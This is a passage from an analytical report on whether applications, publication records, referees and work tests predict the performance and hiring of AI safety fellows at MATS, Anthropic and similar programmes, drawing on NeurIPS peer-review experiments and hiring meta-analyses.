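For cohort 7.0, the applications predicted performance no better than random numbers. Predictions were better for the two cohorts with human review scores, and a separate comparison suggests that much of the improvement came from those scores. In *C5*, MATS used only the reviewers' four scores and got an R² of 0.16 for cohort 8.0 and 0.18 for cohort 9.0, or about 0.12 for both after correction, equivalent to a correlation of 0.35. Automated counts of skills from the résumé had an R² of only about 0.05, hardly more than chance. This is not a fair test of the system that MATS now uses, because the full composite combines much more than these counts. Nobody has yet tested the composite against mentors' ratings,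 since cohort 10.0 had only just begun.

Reviewers can therefore predict a little about how a fellow will do from an application, but it is less clear how much of this comes from the publication record. MATS's summary calls publication record the "most consistent signal across cohorts" and recommends that reviewers keep scoring it. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* goes further and claims that publication record predicts both mentors' ratings and later publications. But the detailed analysis of ratings, *C2*, found no feature that was a strong predictor in every cohort. It singles out research independence as promising. The case for using publication record therefore has to rest on its ability to predict later publications, not ratings.

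Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found a similar problem in medicine when they studied applicants to MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to do research. No measure from the applications predicted how students performed in the programme or how much research they did later, even in comparisons of the top and bottom fifths. Range restriction applies here too, because only accepted applicants had a performance to measure.

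### What predicts later papers

Earlier publications seem to predict later ones. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for predicting whether each fellow would publish after the programme, using all features together, in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0. In cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, where reviewers had scored publication record, that score contributed more to the predictions than any other feature.

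These AUCs are in-sample, meaning MATS tested the predictions on the same people it had used to fit them. The samples were also small. Cohort 8.0 had 21 fellows, ten of whom had published. Statisticians often ask for at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each feature in a model like this, and cohort 8.0 had about one. Cohort 9.0 had 87 fellows, but only 13 had a paper. The margins of error are therefore wide, from 0.56 to 0.97 for cohort 8.0.

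Reviewers didn't score publication record for cohorts 6.0 and 7.0, but the AUCs for those cohorts (0.72 and 0.76) were about the same as for the later cohorts, where they did (0.78 and 0.75). If publication record were much more informative than the rest of an application, the later cohorts should have been noticeably easier to predict.

The 21 fellows are also an unusual group. The tracker lists another 75 people under cohort 8.1, which seems to mean those who stayed for the extension, since they make up 78% of the 96 and about three-quarters of fellows usually continue. If so, the model for cohort 8.0 left out most of the cohort, and probably the fellows reviewers thought most promising. The table shows publication rates for both groups.

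| Cohort | Published, without extension | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% of 26 | 76% of 25 |
| 6 | 62% of 42 | 94% of 33 |
| 7 | 70% of 27 | 80% of 46 |
| 8 | 48% of 21 | 63% of 75 |
| 9 | 14% of 87 | – |

Fellows who stayed on published more in every cohort. They had extra months of funded research and were selected partly for the quality of their research plans, so the gap doesn't show what the extension achieved. The last two rows are lower mostly because those fellows had less time to publish. Fellows from cohort 6.0 had about two years, while those from cohort 9.0 had about six months.

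Even if past papers reliably predicted future ones, that would answer only part of an employer's question. A publication record is bound to look like a good predictor when success is measured by further publications. People who have published before know how to write for reviewers and may like doing it, so they might publish again whether or not their research is good. Someone who does excellent unpublished work inside a company would count as a failure by this measure.

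### References

MATS applicants could name up to two referees, whom an AI system sorted into types. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one. This was the largest gap for any type of referee. By comparison, streams ranked 11.3% of applicants with an academic referee in machine learning and 7.1% of those without one.

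Among empirical-track applicants who reached the last stage, having an AI safety referee was a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.57. People with such referees had often already worked in the field, which would have helped them at earlier stages too.

Only cohort 9.0 has data on both referee type and mentors' ratings. Mentors rated fellows with an AI safety referee 7.65 out of 10 on average, and the others 7.31. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that adding referee type to the reviewers' four scores for 59 fellows did not improve the prediction, with an R² of 0.183 either way. The reviewers' scores apparently already reflected any useful information in the referee's employer.

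A gap of 0.34 points between groups of 32 and 54 could easily be chance. Among the same 86 fellows, there was a larger gap of about half a point between those with an academic referee in machine learning, who scored lower, and the others. A professor's endorsement is very unlikely to make someone worse at research, so this may be another effect of selection, if applicants without such a referee needed to be better in other ways to get in.

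The data cover only where a referee works, not how strong the referee's praise was or whether the mentor knew the referee. So none of this contradicts the employers who rely on recommendations from colleagues they trust.

### A test of research taste

Résumés show little about research taste, so many streams in cohort 10.0 used a work test, a set task that resembles the job. Applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports results for 393 people. Their test scores had a correlation of 0.03 with their composite scores, so the test measures something quite different from the composite, at least among applicants who reached the test.

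The test predicted the streams' choices about as well as the composite did (AUC 0.63 versus 0.62 for the same people). Streams ranked 47% of applicants whose answers exceeded expectations, 28% of those who met them, 21% of those who came near and 12% of those who fell below. Combining the test with the composite raised the AUC to 0.67, although the margin of error just includes no improvement.

MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* makes it less likely that the test is mostly noise, which could also explain the low correlation. Scores on the test's two parts had a correlation of 0.64, so something consistent was affecting people's answers. It could be research taste or skill at writing the kind of answer that the grading scheme rewards.

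AI can supply some of that skill. MATS caught 24 people misusing AI tools on the test, and they averaged 64.2, almost the same as the group that exceeded expectations (64.4). Streams ranked only three of the 24. This suggests streams looked at the test results, or at least at the warnings about cheating, so part of the test's apparent success may come from mentors acting on it. A better check would be whether high scorers from cohort 10.0 later get better ratings.

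### How good are the ratings?

Noise in mentors' ratings limits how accurately anything can predict them. Suppose only half the variation in ratings reflects real differences between fellows, and the rest comes from strict or generous mentors, personal chemistry and luck. Even a perfect assessment of every applicant would then have an R² of only 0.5, and the corrected values of 0.12 to 0.23 would mean that applications account for about a quarter to a half of the real differences. The figure of one half is made up for illustration, because MATS hasn't reported how often two mentors agree about the same fellow.

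The mentor ratings seem fairly crude. Mentors score four qualities separately, but MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single underlying factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in all four scores, compared with about 25% if the qualities were unrelated. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who is impressed by a fellow gives high marks for everything, though some fellows may really be better at everything. Either way, the ratings are a poor way to find out whether a publication record predicts, say, research execution but not commitment to the field.

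Mentors' average ratings of fellows have hardly changed either. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports averages between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts, although the selection process changed. MATS infers that the quality of applicants probably limits the quality of fellows more than the selection process does. But mentors may be rating each fellow against others they have worked with, in which case the average would stay near 7.3 even if later cohorts were much better.

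Reviewers also grade each fellow's research plan during the programme, and their grades agree only weakly with mentors' ratings. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts. The grades had almost no relationship with later publication. A plan written part-way through a project is much closer to the fellow's actual research than an application is. If experienced reviewers can't predict mentors' opinions or later papers well from the plan, it is less surprising that applications don't predict them well either.

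### Evidence from first impressions

Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, argues in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) that judgements of newcomers are unreliable. Chan notes that most applications contain little information and that reviewers spend little time on them. First-round reviewers for UC Berkeley's AI PhD programme, for instance, are expected to spend about ten minutes on each. Chan considers the number of publications a relatively weak indicator of success in research. Research taste is hard to judge in beginners, because almost everyone starts with badly thought-out ideas and improves with practice.

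The post cites several careers as evidence. OpenAI twice rejected Chan for an internship without an interview, and Chan later received offers from other AI laboratories. Beth Barnes had never reached the interview stage for an internship at a big technology company, but by the time of the post she was running an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center. These examples show that a rejected applicant can become a good researcher, but not how often it happens. They are also less likely to include people whom employers were right to reject.

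Barnes also found it hard to judge people after long work trials. She wanted to know how fast someone would improve, but a trial mostly shows what they can already do. Results also seemed to depend on things like whether the person worked from the office and how much attention she had given them. She would have liked to try everyone out in their best circumstances, but didn't have the time.

The post's most useful numbers are in an appendix and come from an anonymous senior researcher. The researcher listed 60 people they had met before 2021 who were junior at the time and already wanted to work on AI safety. For each one, the researcher guessed how promising the person had seemed when they met, then rated how promising the person seemed now. On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people who now seemed most promising had originally struck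 the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The researcher's early ratings were therefore about right on average, but often wrong about individuals. If the changes followed a bell curve, about one person in seven had their rating change by more than two points, which is a lot when most ratings lay between 5 and 8. The correlation between the early and later ratings depends on how spread out the ratings were, which the post doesn't report. It would be about 0.35 if the standard deviation was 1.2 at both times, 0.06 if it was 1.0, and 0.58 if it was 1.5.

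This is one person's memory of first meetings, and the researcher warned against taking it too seriously. Someone who knows how a career turned out may remember having seen it coming, which would make the early ratings look more accurate than they were. On the other hand, some of the changes must reflect people who really improved or lost interest, and no assessment at a first meeting could have predicted all of that. The ratings also aren't direct evidence about papers, since the researcher judged people from a conversation.

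A comment added to the post in late 2024 argues that the problem had become worse. More people wanted to enter the field while many mentors had gone back to their own research, so employers and programmes relied more on rules of thumb to judge newcomers.

### From choosing fellows to hiring staff

MATS fellows work under supervision, so their ratings don't show how well they would do in a job where they must choose their own questions. A fellow who got a low rating because they disliked the mentor's question might do well in such a job. MATS hasn't compared its application scores with alumni's later job performance.

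Employers also choose from a different group than MATS did. By the time MATS fellows apply for jobs, they have all passed the same selection process, and many have a paper from the programme. Their application scores vary less than those of the 2,200 original applicants, so any score that MATS used will probably help employers even less in choosing between them.

MATS could avoid range restriction, at least when measuring performance by later publications. Mentors can rate only the applicants who became fellows, but anyone can look up papers by the applicants MATS rejected. Comparing all 2,200 applicants would show whether publication record predicts later papers across the whole range. The comparison would need to account for the mentor and stipend that only fellows had to help them write papers.

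## Fellowship outcomes: papers written and jobs obtained

Several fellowships publish how many of their fellows write papers and how many find jobs. Both figures are often high, but the fellowships don't usually say how many of the fellows who found jobs had written papers.

### Anthropic's fellows

When Anthropic announced its fellowship in late 2024, it wanted every fellow to finish a paper as first or joint first author. The first cohort had room for 10 to 15 people, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Over 80% of the fellows produced papers, and Anthropic hired over 40%. In a group that small, one fellow changes either percentage by seven to ten points.

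In early 2026, Anthropic still gave that cohort's 80% figure in a job posting as the result for its "previous cohorts". The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a later notice, applies it to only one of the earlier cohorts.

The newest figures are lower. In its call for fellows to start in January 2027, Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company to work on safety. Later fellows may have done no worse, because some of the 200 have had little time to publish, and "published work" may not mean the same as "produced papers". The hiring rate is more striking, because it stayed above a third as the programme grew.

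These percentages don't show whether fellows with papers were more likely to get a job. Suppose a programme has 100 fellows, 65 of whom publish and 35 of whom join the company. The table shows three of the possibilities.

| Who gets hired | Hired, of the 65 with papers | Hired, of the 35 without |
|---|---|---|
| Only fellows with papers | 35 (54%) | 0 |
| Fellows with and without papers, at the same rate | 23 (35%) | 12 (34%) |
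| Only fellows without papers | 0 | 35 (100%) |

The last row is absurd, but the totals alone can't rule it out.

Anthropic also relies less on a fellow's paper than other employers do, because its own researchers have supervised the work. A newcomer could better judge a paper's value by knowing how often fellows get jobs with employers who have never worked with them. Anthropic mentions "many more" fellows who went into safety work elsewhere, but gives no number.

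### Two programmes with higher job figures

Over 80% of the first cohort of Astra, a five-month fellowship in Berkeley, now work full-time in AI safety, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London, reports that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. These figures count jobs with any employer in the field, so they aren't comparable with the share of fellows hired by Anthropic.

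LASR Labs is unusually open about producing credentials, promising participants a published result and evidence that they can do research. Participants spend a week comparing possible projects, then twelve weeks writing a paper in teams of three or four. Since everyone works on a paper, comparing alumni can't show how similar people would have done without one. It could show whether conference acceptance matters, since LASR reports that leading conferences accepted 50% of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. But each cohort writes only a handful of papers, and three or four people share each result, so there are few separate cases to compare.

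Some participants probably had good job prospects before they joined. LASR has taken engineers with ten years at Google and people with doctorates in physics or chemistry, as well as undergraduates. A 90% employment rate would be more informative if LASR also reported how many of the undergraduates found jobs.

### What MATS alumni reported

MATS has released more detail about outcomes than most fellowships. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. This figure counts LessWrong posts, which were the most common type of publication.

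Because the response rate was low, the true share who had published could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the people who didn't reply had published anything, to 85%, if all of them had. Alumni whose careers were going well were probably more willing to answer.

Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If the rest did equally well, about 25 people accepted offers. About 35 respondents were working or interning in AI safety, so some had presumably found their positions without ordinary interviews, for instance by founding an organisation or continuing a doctorate. MATS didn't report whether the people with offers were the ones who had published.

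The survey also asked how MATS had helped alumni with these applications. More of them mentioned research or technical skills (49%) than legible career capital (38%), which would include a paper. One person credited their job in the field to both the skills they had built and their workshop paper. Even people who were hired may be unable to tell how much each helped, since they never find out whether the employer would have hired them without the paper.

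In the same survey, 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. MATS reports these two answers as one group, though they cover a wide range of confidence.

A newer survey, of MATS alumni in 2025, has more respondents, but its employment figures are hard to use. Its table reports that 94% of one recent extension group of 18 people worked for an AI safety organisation, while the accompanying text gives 50–80% across cohorts. The table also has all 18 working at frontier AI companies, which is hard to believe. Since 33% of the group had published, the 94% figure would suggest that people can easily get jobs without papers, if it were reliable. MATS advises readers to treat the survey as an upper bound.

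### Papers without jobs

Other MATS records show more clearly that fellows can publish and still struggle to get the jobs they want. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that, at the end of the programme, over 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a successful career in AI safety, more than named anything else. The figure for an earlier cohort was 75%, according to MATS. These answers show what fellows believed employers wanted, and the fellows could have been wrong.

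Fewer winter fellows named their publication record at the end of the programme than at the start, whereas the number had risen during the previous summer's programme. MATS took this as a sign that the winter fellows had more deliberately pursued publishable work and had changed direction less often. If so, some fellows chose projects partly for their chance of a paper, though that may also have helped them stick to one direction.

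Mentors were more optimistic about papers than about jobs. Rocket and colleagues report mentors' views on what 56 of the fellows could achieve within a year if they wanted to. Mentors thought 77% (43 fellows) could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 41% (23 fellows) could get a job offer from an AI laboratory's safety team. They therefore considered at least 20 fellows capable of writing the paper but not of getting the job offer. Mentors may have thought the job required other abilities, or they may have known how few vacancies there were.

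A later follow-up allows a rough check on these forecasts. Of the same cohort, 36 people stayed for a four-month extension, and MATS contacted them again about five months after it ended. About 75% had published their results in some form, such as a paper, a blog post or code. A conference had accepted work from somewhere between 43% and 57% of them. (MATS gives 57% in one place as a share of the whole group and in another as a share of those who published.)

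The job results were worse. Most of the group had hoped to work at a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person joined such a company in a technical role outside safety. Of the 18 people who answered the follow-up, 11 were working full-time on AI safety, many of them as independent researchers, and three were unemployed.

The mentors' forecasts therefore seem to have been more accurate for papers than for jobs. The comparison is loose because some people who could have got an offer may not have tried, and only half the extension group replied. Five months may also be too short to judge. Ryan Kidd of MATS has since said that Anthropic wouldn't have hired Sara Price, a participant quoted in the follow-up, without MATS.

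The fellows' concerns suggest why a paper wasn't enough. Many worried about job adverts that asked for three to five years of engineering experience. Others needed visas or lived far from the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the jobs are. MATS added that some had no backup plan when their first choice fell through, and that others lacked the necessary technical skills or research experience.

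### One fellowship after another

People who can't get a job straight away may do another fellowship. In the dataset of 647 people from nine late-stage fellowships, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, including 13 who had done one before and another after. The count of those who did one after is probably too low, since the dataset includes people who were still in their fellowship.

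The pattern differs between programmes.

| Fellowship | People in dataset | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |

People tend to arrive at MATS from other fellowships and to leave ERA, a Cambridge programme, for other fellowships. This fits with people accumulating credentials, starting with whichever programme will take them and using it to get into a more prestigious one. It fits equally well with people building skills, if MATS expects more of its fellows from the first day. Extensions could also explain part of the difference. Most MATS fellows can stay on for an extension, which doesn't count as a second fellowship, while someone who wants six more months after a shorter programme has to apply elsewhere.

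There are individual examples of both skill-building and a lack of jobs. One person who attended MATS in 2023 later learned more machine learning at ARENA and wished they had waited a year, because they would have got more out of MATS. Some fellows in the 2024 extension wondered whether joining MATS again was their best realistic option, which sounds more like a shortage of jobs.

The dataset can't show how common each reason is, because it doesn't record who applied for jobs between fellowships or who already had a paper. If people repeat fellowships mainly because they lack credentials, those who finish one without a paper should be more likely to do another. But those people may also have learned the least and need more training. A high rate of repeat fellowships among people who already have good papers and keep applying for jobs would be better evidence that the field has too few jobs.

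### Ability, supervision and timing

Even if a programme published separate hiring rates for fellows with and without papers, the gap between them wouldn't measure how much a paper helps a fellow get hired. Suppose a programme has 50 strong fellows and 50 weaker ones, and employers ignore papers. Among the strong fellows, 80% finish a paper and 60% get a job, compared with 50% and 20% of the weaker fellows.

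Forty strong fellows and 25 weaker ones then have papers. Of these 65 fellows, 29 (45%) get jobs, compared with 11 (31%) of the 35 without papers. The gap is about 13 percentage points even though the papers have no effect, because strong fellows are more likely to get both papers and jobs.

Supervision can produce the same pattern. A mentor impressed by a fellow may help them finish the paper and also hire them or recommend them to a colleague. Many LASR participants have continued working with their supervisors. More MATS fellows saw funding as an obstacle after the winter 2023–24 programme than at its start. MATS suggested that this might be because fewer mentors than usual had hired their fellows straight away.

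Timing can distort the apparent effect of papers on hiring. A fellow who gets an early offer may start the job and never finish the paper, which would make papers look less useful than they are. Another may publish only after getting a job, with the help of its salary and colleagues, which would make papers look more useful than they are. Any survey that counts papers written "during or since" a fellowship, as the MATS survey did, will include papers that came too late to help fellows get hired.

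### The audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety checked what 17 of the field's training programmes had published about their results. None had published results for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. The audit covered only public material, so some programmes may have done better evaluations privately. ML4Good, another training programme, published its own impact assessment in response and plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

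The audit proposed applying the method of the study of American high school diplomas to fellowships, by comparing people whom a programme narrowly accepted with people it narrowly rejected. Most programmes already have the application scores this needs. If the accepted group is much more likely to be working in AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably made a difference. Researchers could find most of the outcomes on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, without a survey. They would need consent or another legal basis to reuse the application scores. Since most cohorts are small, they would also have to combine data from several programmes.

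In defence of MATS, Kidd argued that it mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster, so it matters less whether they would have got there eventually. Kidd also argued that its fellows would presumably have taken a full-time safety job if offered one, and cited the 2024 survey and Marius Hobbhahn's view that Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS.

The point about speed is reasonable, but it makes a comparison group more useful, because the time until someone's first safety job is easy to measure for both accepted and rejected applicants. Someone with no job offer on the day a fellowship starts might also have received one six months later without the fellowship. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have done MATS without a stipend, and people that determined may well have found another way into the field.

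Kidd objected most strongly to a different proposal, from a reader who wanted MATS to choose by lottery among its best applicants. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and Kidd feared that giving them slightly weaker ones would waste the time of the field's best researchers when there may be only a few years left before very advanced AI. He also thought the results would take too long, since the most important outcomes appear 6 to 18 months after the programme. Neither problem applies to past cohorts, because MATS has already chosen those fellows and their careers are under way.

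Another criticism, which is harder to answer, is that a comparison around the cutoff measures only what a programme does for the people who barely got in. An organiser at ML4Good said it runs its programme mostly for the top three participants, who often have more impact than the other twelve combined. When another reader raised a similar worry, the audit's author replied that the most impressive applicants were also the most likely to have found a job in the field without help. Nobody in the discussion offered data on this.

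Choosing the cutoff would be awkward at MATS, because each stream ranks its own applicants. One solution is to compare the last person each stream made an offer to with the first person on its waiting list. Anyone later admitted from the waiting list should stay in the waiting-list group, since moving them would make the two groups less alike.

Comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones would measure the effect of the whole fellowship, including its training, contacts, name and mentor's reference. The accepted applicants would also write more papers, but nobody could tell from this comparison how much of their success in getting jobs was due to the papers.

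### Comparing fellows with and without a paper

To isolate the paper, researchers would have to compare fellows from the same programme who all had the training and the name on their CV. A study could work like this:

1. Include only fellows who are looking for a job, and leave out those with a job or doctorate to return to.
2. Choose a date, such as one month after the programme ends, and record who has a public paper by then. Exclude anyone who already has an offer.
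3. Match fellows with papers to fellows without them who had the same mentor, similar application scores and a similar rating from the mentor halfway through. The halfway rating matters because it comes before anyone knows how the project will turn out.
4. Count interviews and offers over the next year, and separate employers who had worked with the fellow from those who hadn't.
5. Ask the new managers to rate the people they hired, to see whether those with papers are also better at the job.

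A paper should matter most to employers who don't know the fellow. If fellows with papers had more success than other fellows only when applying to their own mentors' organisations, the papers themselves probably wouldn't be the reason.

Matching can't remove every difference, since fellows who finished a paper may have been more persistent in ways the scores didn't measure. The most convincing cases would be fellows who lost a paper through bad luck, such as when another team published the same result first or a company withdrew the model they were studying. Their mentors could confirm that the work had been going well.

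The study would also need enough fellows to detect an effect. If a paper raised the chance of an interview from 30% to 55%, about 60 fellows in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If it raised the chance only to 40%, the study would need about 350 in each group. A single large programme could detect the bigger effect by combining a few cohorts, but detecting the smaller one would probably require several programmes to share their records.

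## Experiments on peer review, work tests and AI-written applications

Matching can make fellows with and without papers more alike, but an experiment with invented CVs could make applicants identical except for the paper. None of the sources read for this report describes such an experiment in AI safety. The closest evidence comes from machine-learning conferences and from hiring in other fields.

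### Two committees for the same paper

The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, tested their reviewing in 2014. They sent about a tenth of the submissions, chosen at random, to two committees that decided independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version at NeurIPS 2021, where the reviewers didn't know they were taking part.

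| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 (13%) | 99 (11%) |
| Only one accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 (61%) | 580 (66%) |
| Chance that the other committee rejects an accepted paper | 49% | 51% |
| Chance that the other committee accepts a rejected paper | 18% | 15% |

The 580 papers include 118 whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews.

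The 2021 committees disagreed about 23% of papers, whereas they would have disagreed about 35% if they had accepted the same share by lottery. Some of the disagreements were over papers that could have gone either way, and the disagreement rate drops to 16% if near misses count as agreement. But for 24 papers, everyone on one committee wanted to accept and everyone on the other wanted to reject.

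Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score from 2014 into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's strictness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed strictness, personal opinion accounted for half of the remaining variation. Averaging the scores of three or four reviewers reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it.

Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations seven years later was 0.05. This is probably partly because all 414 had scored well enough to get in, which narrowed the range of scores. Among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but not good ones, and that the field should put less weight on top conference papers when judging individual researchers.

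### What one acceptance is worth

In the 2021 experiment, a committee accepted about 23% of papers overall, 49% of those the other committee accepted, and 15% of those the other committee rejected. An acceptance on a CV is therefore moderately good evidence about a paper. A rejection is weak evidence, because most papers are rejected and about one in seven of those would have been accepted by different reviewers.

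The committees' average scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.59. If scores follow a bell curve and the top 23% get in, accepted papers are on average about one standard deviation better than a typical submission, by the standards the committees share, and rejected papers are about 0.3 standard deviations worse. A randomly chosen accepted paper would then be better than a randomly chosen rejected one nearly nine times in ten. Acceptance is less useful to an employer choosing between serious applicants, because many of their papers will be close to the borderline, where the decision is mostly luck.

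All of this concerns the paper, not how much of it was the applicant's own work.

NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks or "spotlights", but this adds surprisingly little to the evidence that acceptance provides. In 2021 the two committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for these honours and agreed on only three. The other committee rejected the paper in 26 of those 54 cases (48%), only slightly below the 51% for ordinary accepted papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues also found that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

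NeurIPS 2021 unintentionally came close to running the missing experiment on whether an accepted paper helps its authors get hired. The organisers sent 882 randomly chosen papers to two committees and accepted each one if either committee wanted it, unless someone found a fatal flaw. This added 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. Researchers could compare the later careers of authors in this group with those of other authors. But if an acceptance raised an author's chance of a job by 25 percentage points, the 92 extra acceptances would raise the group's average by only about 2.6 points, which is probably too little to detect.

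Both experiments took place before reviewers had capable AI assistants. At ICML 2026, the organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited use. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Dudík (2026) found that the choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence. But in a later survey, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, so the experiment measured the effect of the policies rather than of AI use itself. The near-zero average effect also doesn't show whether two committees would agree more or less often now than in 2021. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* reports an analysis that classified about one in five ICLR 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated. If many reviewers rely on similar models, committees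 could agree more often without judging papers any better.

### Well-known co-authors

Fellows often publish with mentors who are much better known than they are. In 2017, WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, tested the effect of names by giving each submission to four reviewers, only two of whom could see who the authors were and where they worked. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) estimate that seeing a famous author's name multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63. The multiplier was 1.58 for a top university and 2.10 for a top company. By these estimates, a paper with a 25% chance of being recommended by a reviewer who can't see the names would have about a 35% chance if the reviewer saw a famous author or a top university, and 41% for a top company.

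The experiment measured reviewers' scores, not final decisions, and reviewers weren't randomly matched to papers. They first said which papers they wanted to review, and those who could see names preferred papers from top institutions. Tomkins and colleagues also describe a better-controlled test in medicine. An orthopaedics journal sent reviewers a fabricated study under the names of two past presidents of the field's American academy. Reviewers who could see the names were significantly more favourable than those who couldn't. They all had the same manuscript, so its quality can't explain the difference.

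NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers, which protects its decisions from much of this effect, although a reviewer may recognise a paper from its preprint. Employers can see the names on preprints, forum posts and CVs. If they react as the WSDM reviewers did, they will favour a fellow whose mentor works at a leading AI company over one who did equally good work with an unknown mentor. Some of that preference may be reasonable, because being chosen by a good mentor is also evidence of the fellow's ability. But an employer who is impressed by the mentor's name, the paper's reception and the mentor's reference may be counting the same fact three times.

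### Work tests and interviews

Employers can also run their own tests of applicants. A 2022 meta-analysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues pooled studies of how well different hiring methods predict job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared its estimates with those of an influential 1998 review. The evidence is observational, because the pooled studies correlated people's scores with their performance at work and didn't randomly assign employers to hiring methods.

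The table's last column converts the newer correlation into the chance that the higher-scoring of two applicants also does the job better, assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Better scorer does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Biographical questions, scored using past results | 0.35 | 0.38 | 62% |
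| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers by a fixed standard. AI safety employers call a work sample a work test.

Most of the large reductions come from correcting one mistake about range restriction. Some studies test applicants and later compare the scores of those hired with their job performance. The scores of those hired vary much less than the scores of all applicants, so the correlation needs a large upward correction. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job and whom the employer had usually chosen by other means. Their scores vary only slightly less than applicants' scores, yet earlier reviews applied the large correction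 to these studies too. Suppose a study of current employees finds a correlation of 0.25. If applicants' scores vary 5% more than employees' scores, the correct figure is about 0.26, but a reviewer who assumes they vary 50% more gets 0.36.

Some personnel psychologists argue that Sackett and colleagues' corrections are too small, especially for cognitive ability. If so, the true values lie between the two columns.

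Structured interviews have the highest average correlation, but their results vary most between settings. The estimates imply that about nine in ten employers could expect a correlation above 0.21 from a work sample and above 0.18 from a structured interview, so neither is clearly the safer choice. Across combinations of up to five common methods, the average correlation is 0.47, slightly below the 0.51 that the older figures imply.

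The meta-analysis has no figure for publication records. The closest comparison may be biographical questions, which ask applicants about their past in a standard form. Scores on these correlate with job performance at 0.38 when the scoring is based on data about how earlier employees performed, but at only 0.22 when experts decide what should count. AI safety employers who score papers by judgement are using the weaker approach. To use the stronger one, they would need to keep applicants' scores and compare them with later performance, and few hire enough people to do that alone.

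Research jobs may differ from the jobs in the pooled studies. A work sample suits a job made up of similar tasks, such as fixing code, better than one that depends on choosing a good question and pursuing it for a year. Performance in research is also hard to rate, because a project that fails may have been worth trying. Sackett and colleagues add that work samples and knowledge tests aren't generally suitable for entry-level jobs that people learn after they are hired. That limitation partly applies to fellowships that train newcomers, but not to laboratories that want someone to work alone from the first week.

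A paper is a work sample that takes much longer to produce than any test. It can show persistence and judgement that a five-hour task can't. However, employers can't compare papers as easily as Neel Nanda can compare attempts at the same ten-hour task.

### When anyone can write a good application

*Making Talk Cheap*, by the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, shows what happened to a written signal when AI made it easy to produce. It uses records from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how well proposals were tailored to the job, and click times to estimate how long each worker spent reading the advert and writing.

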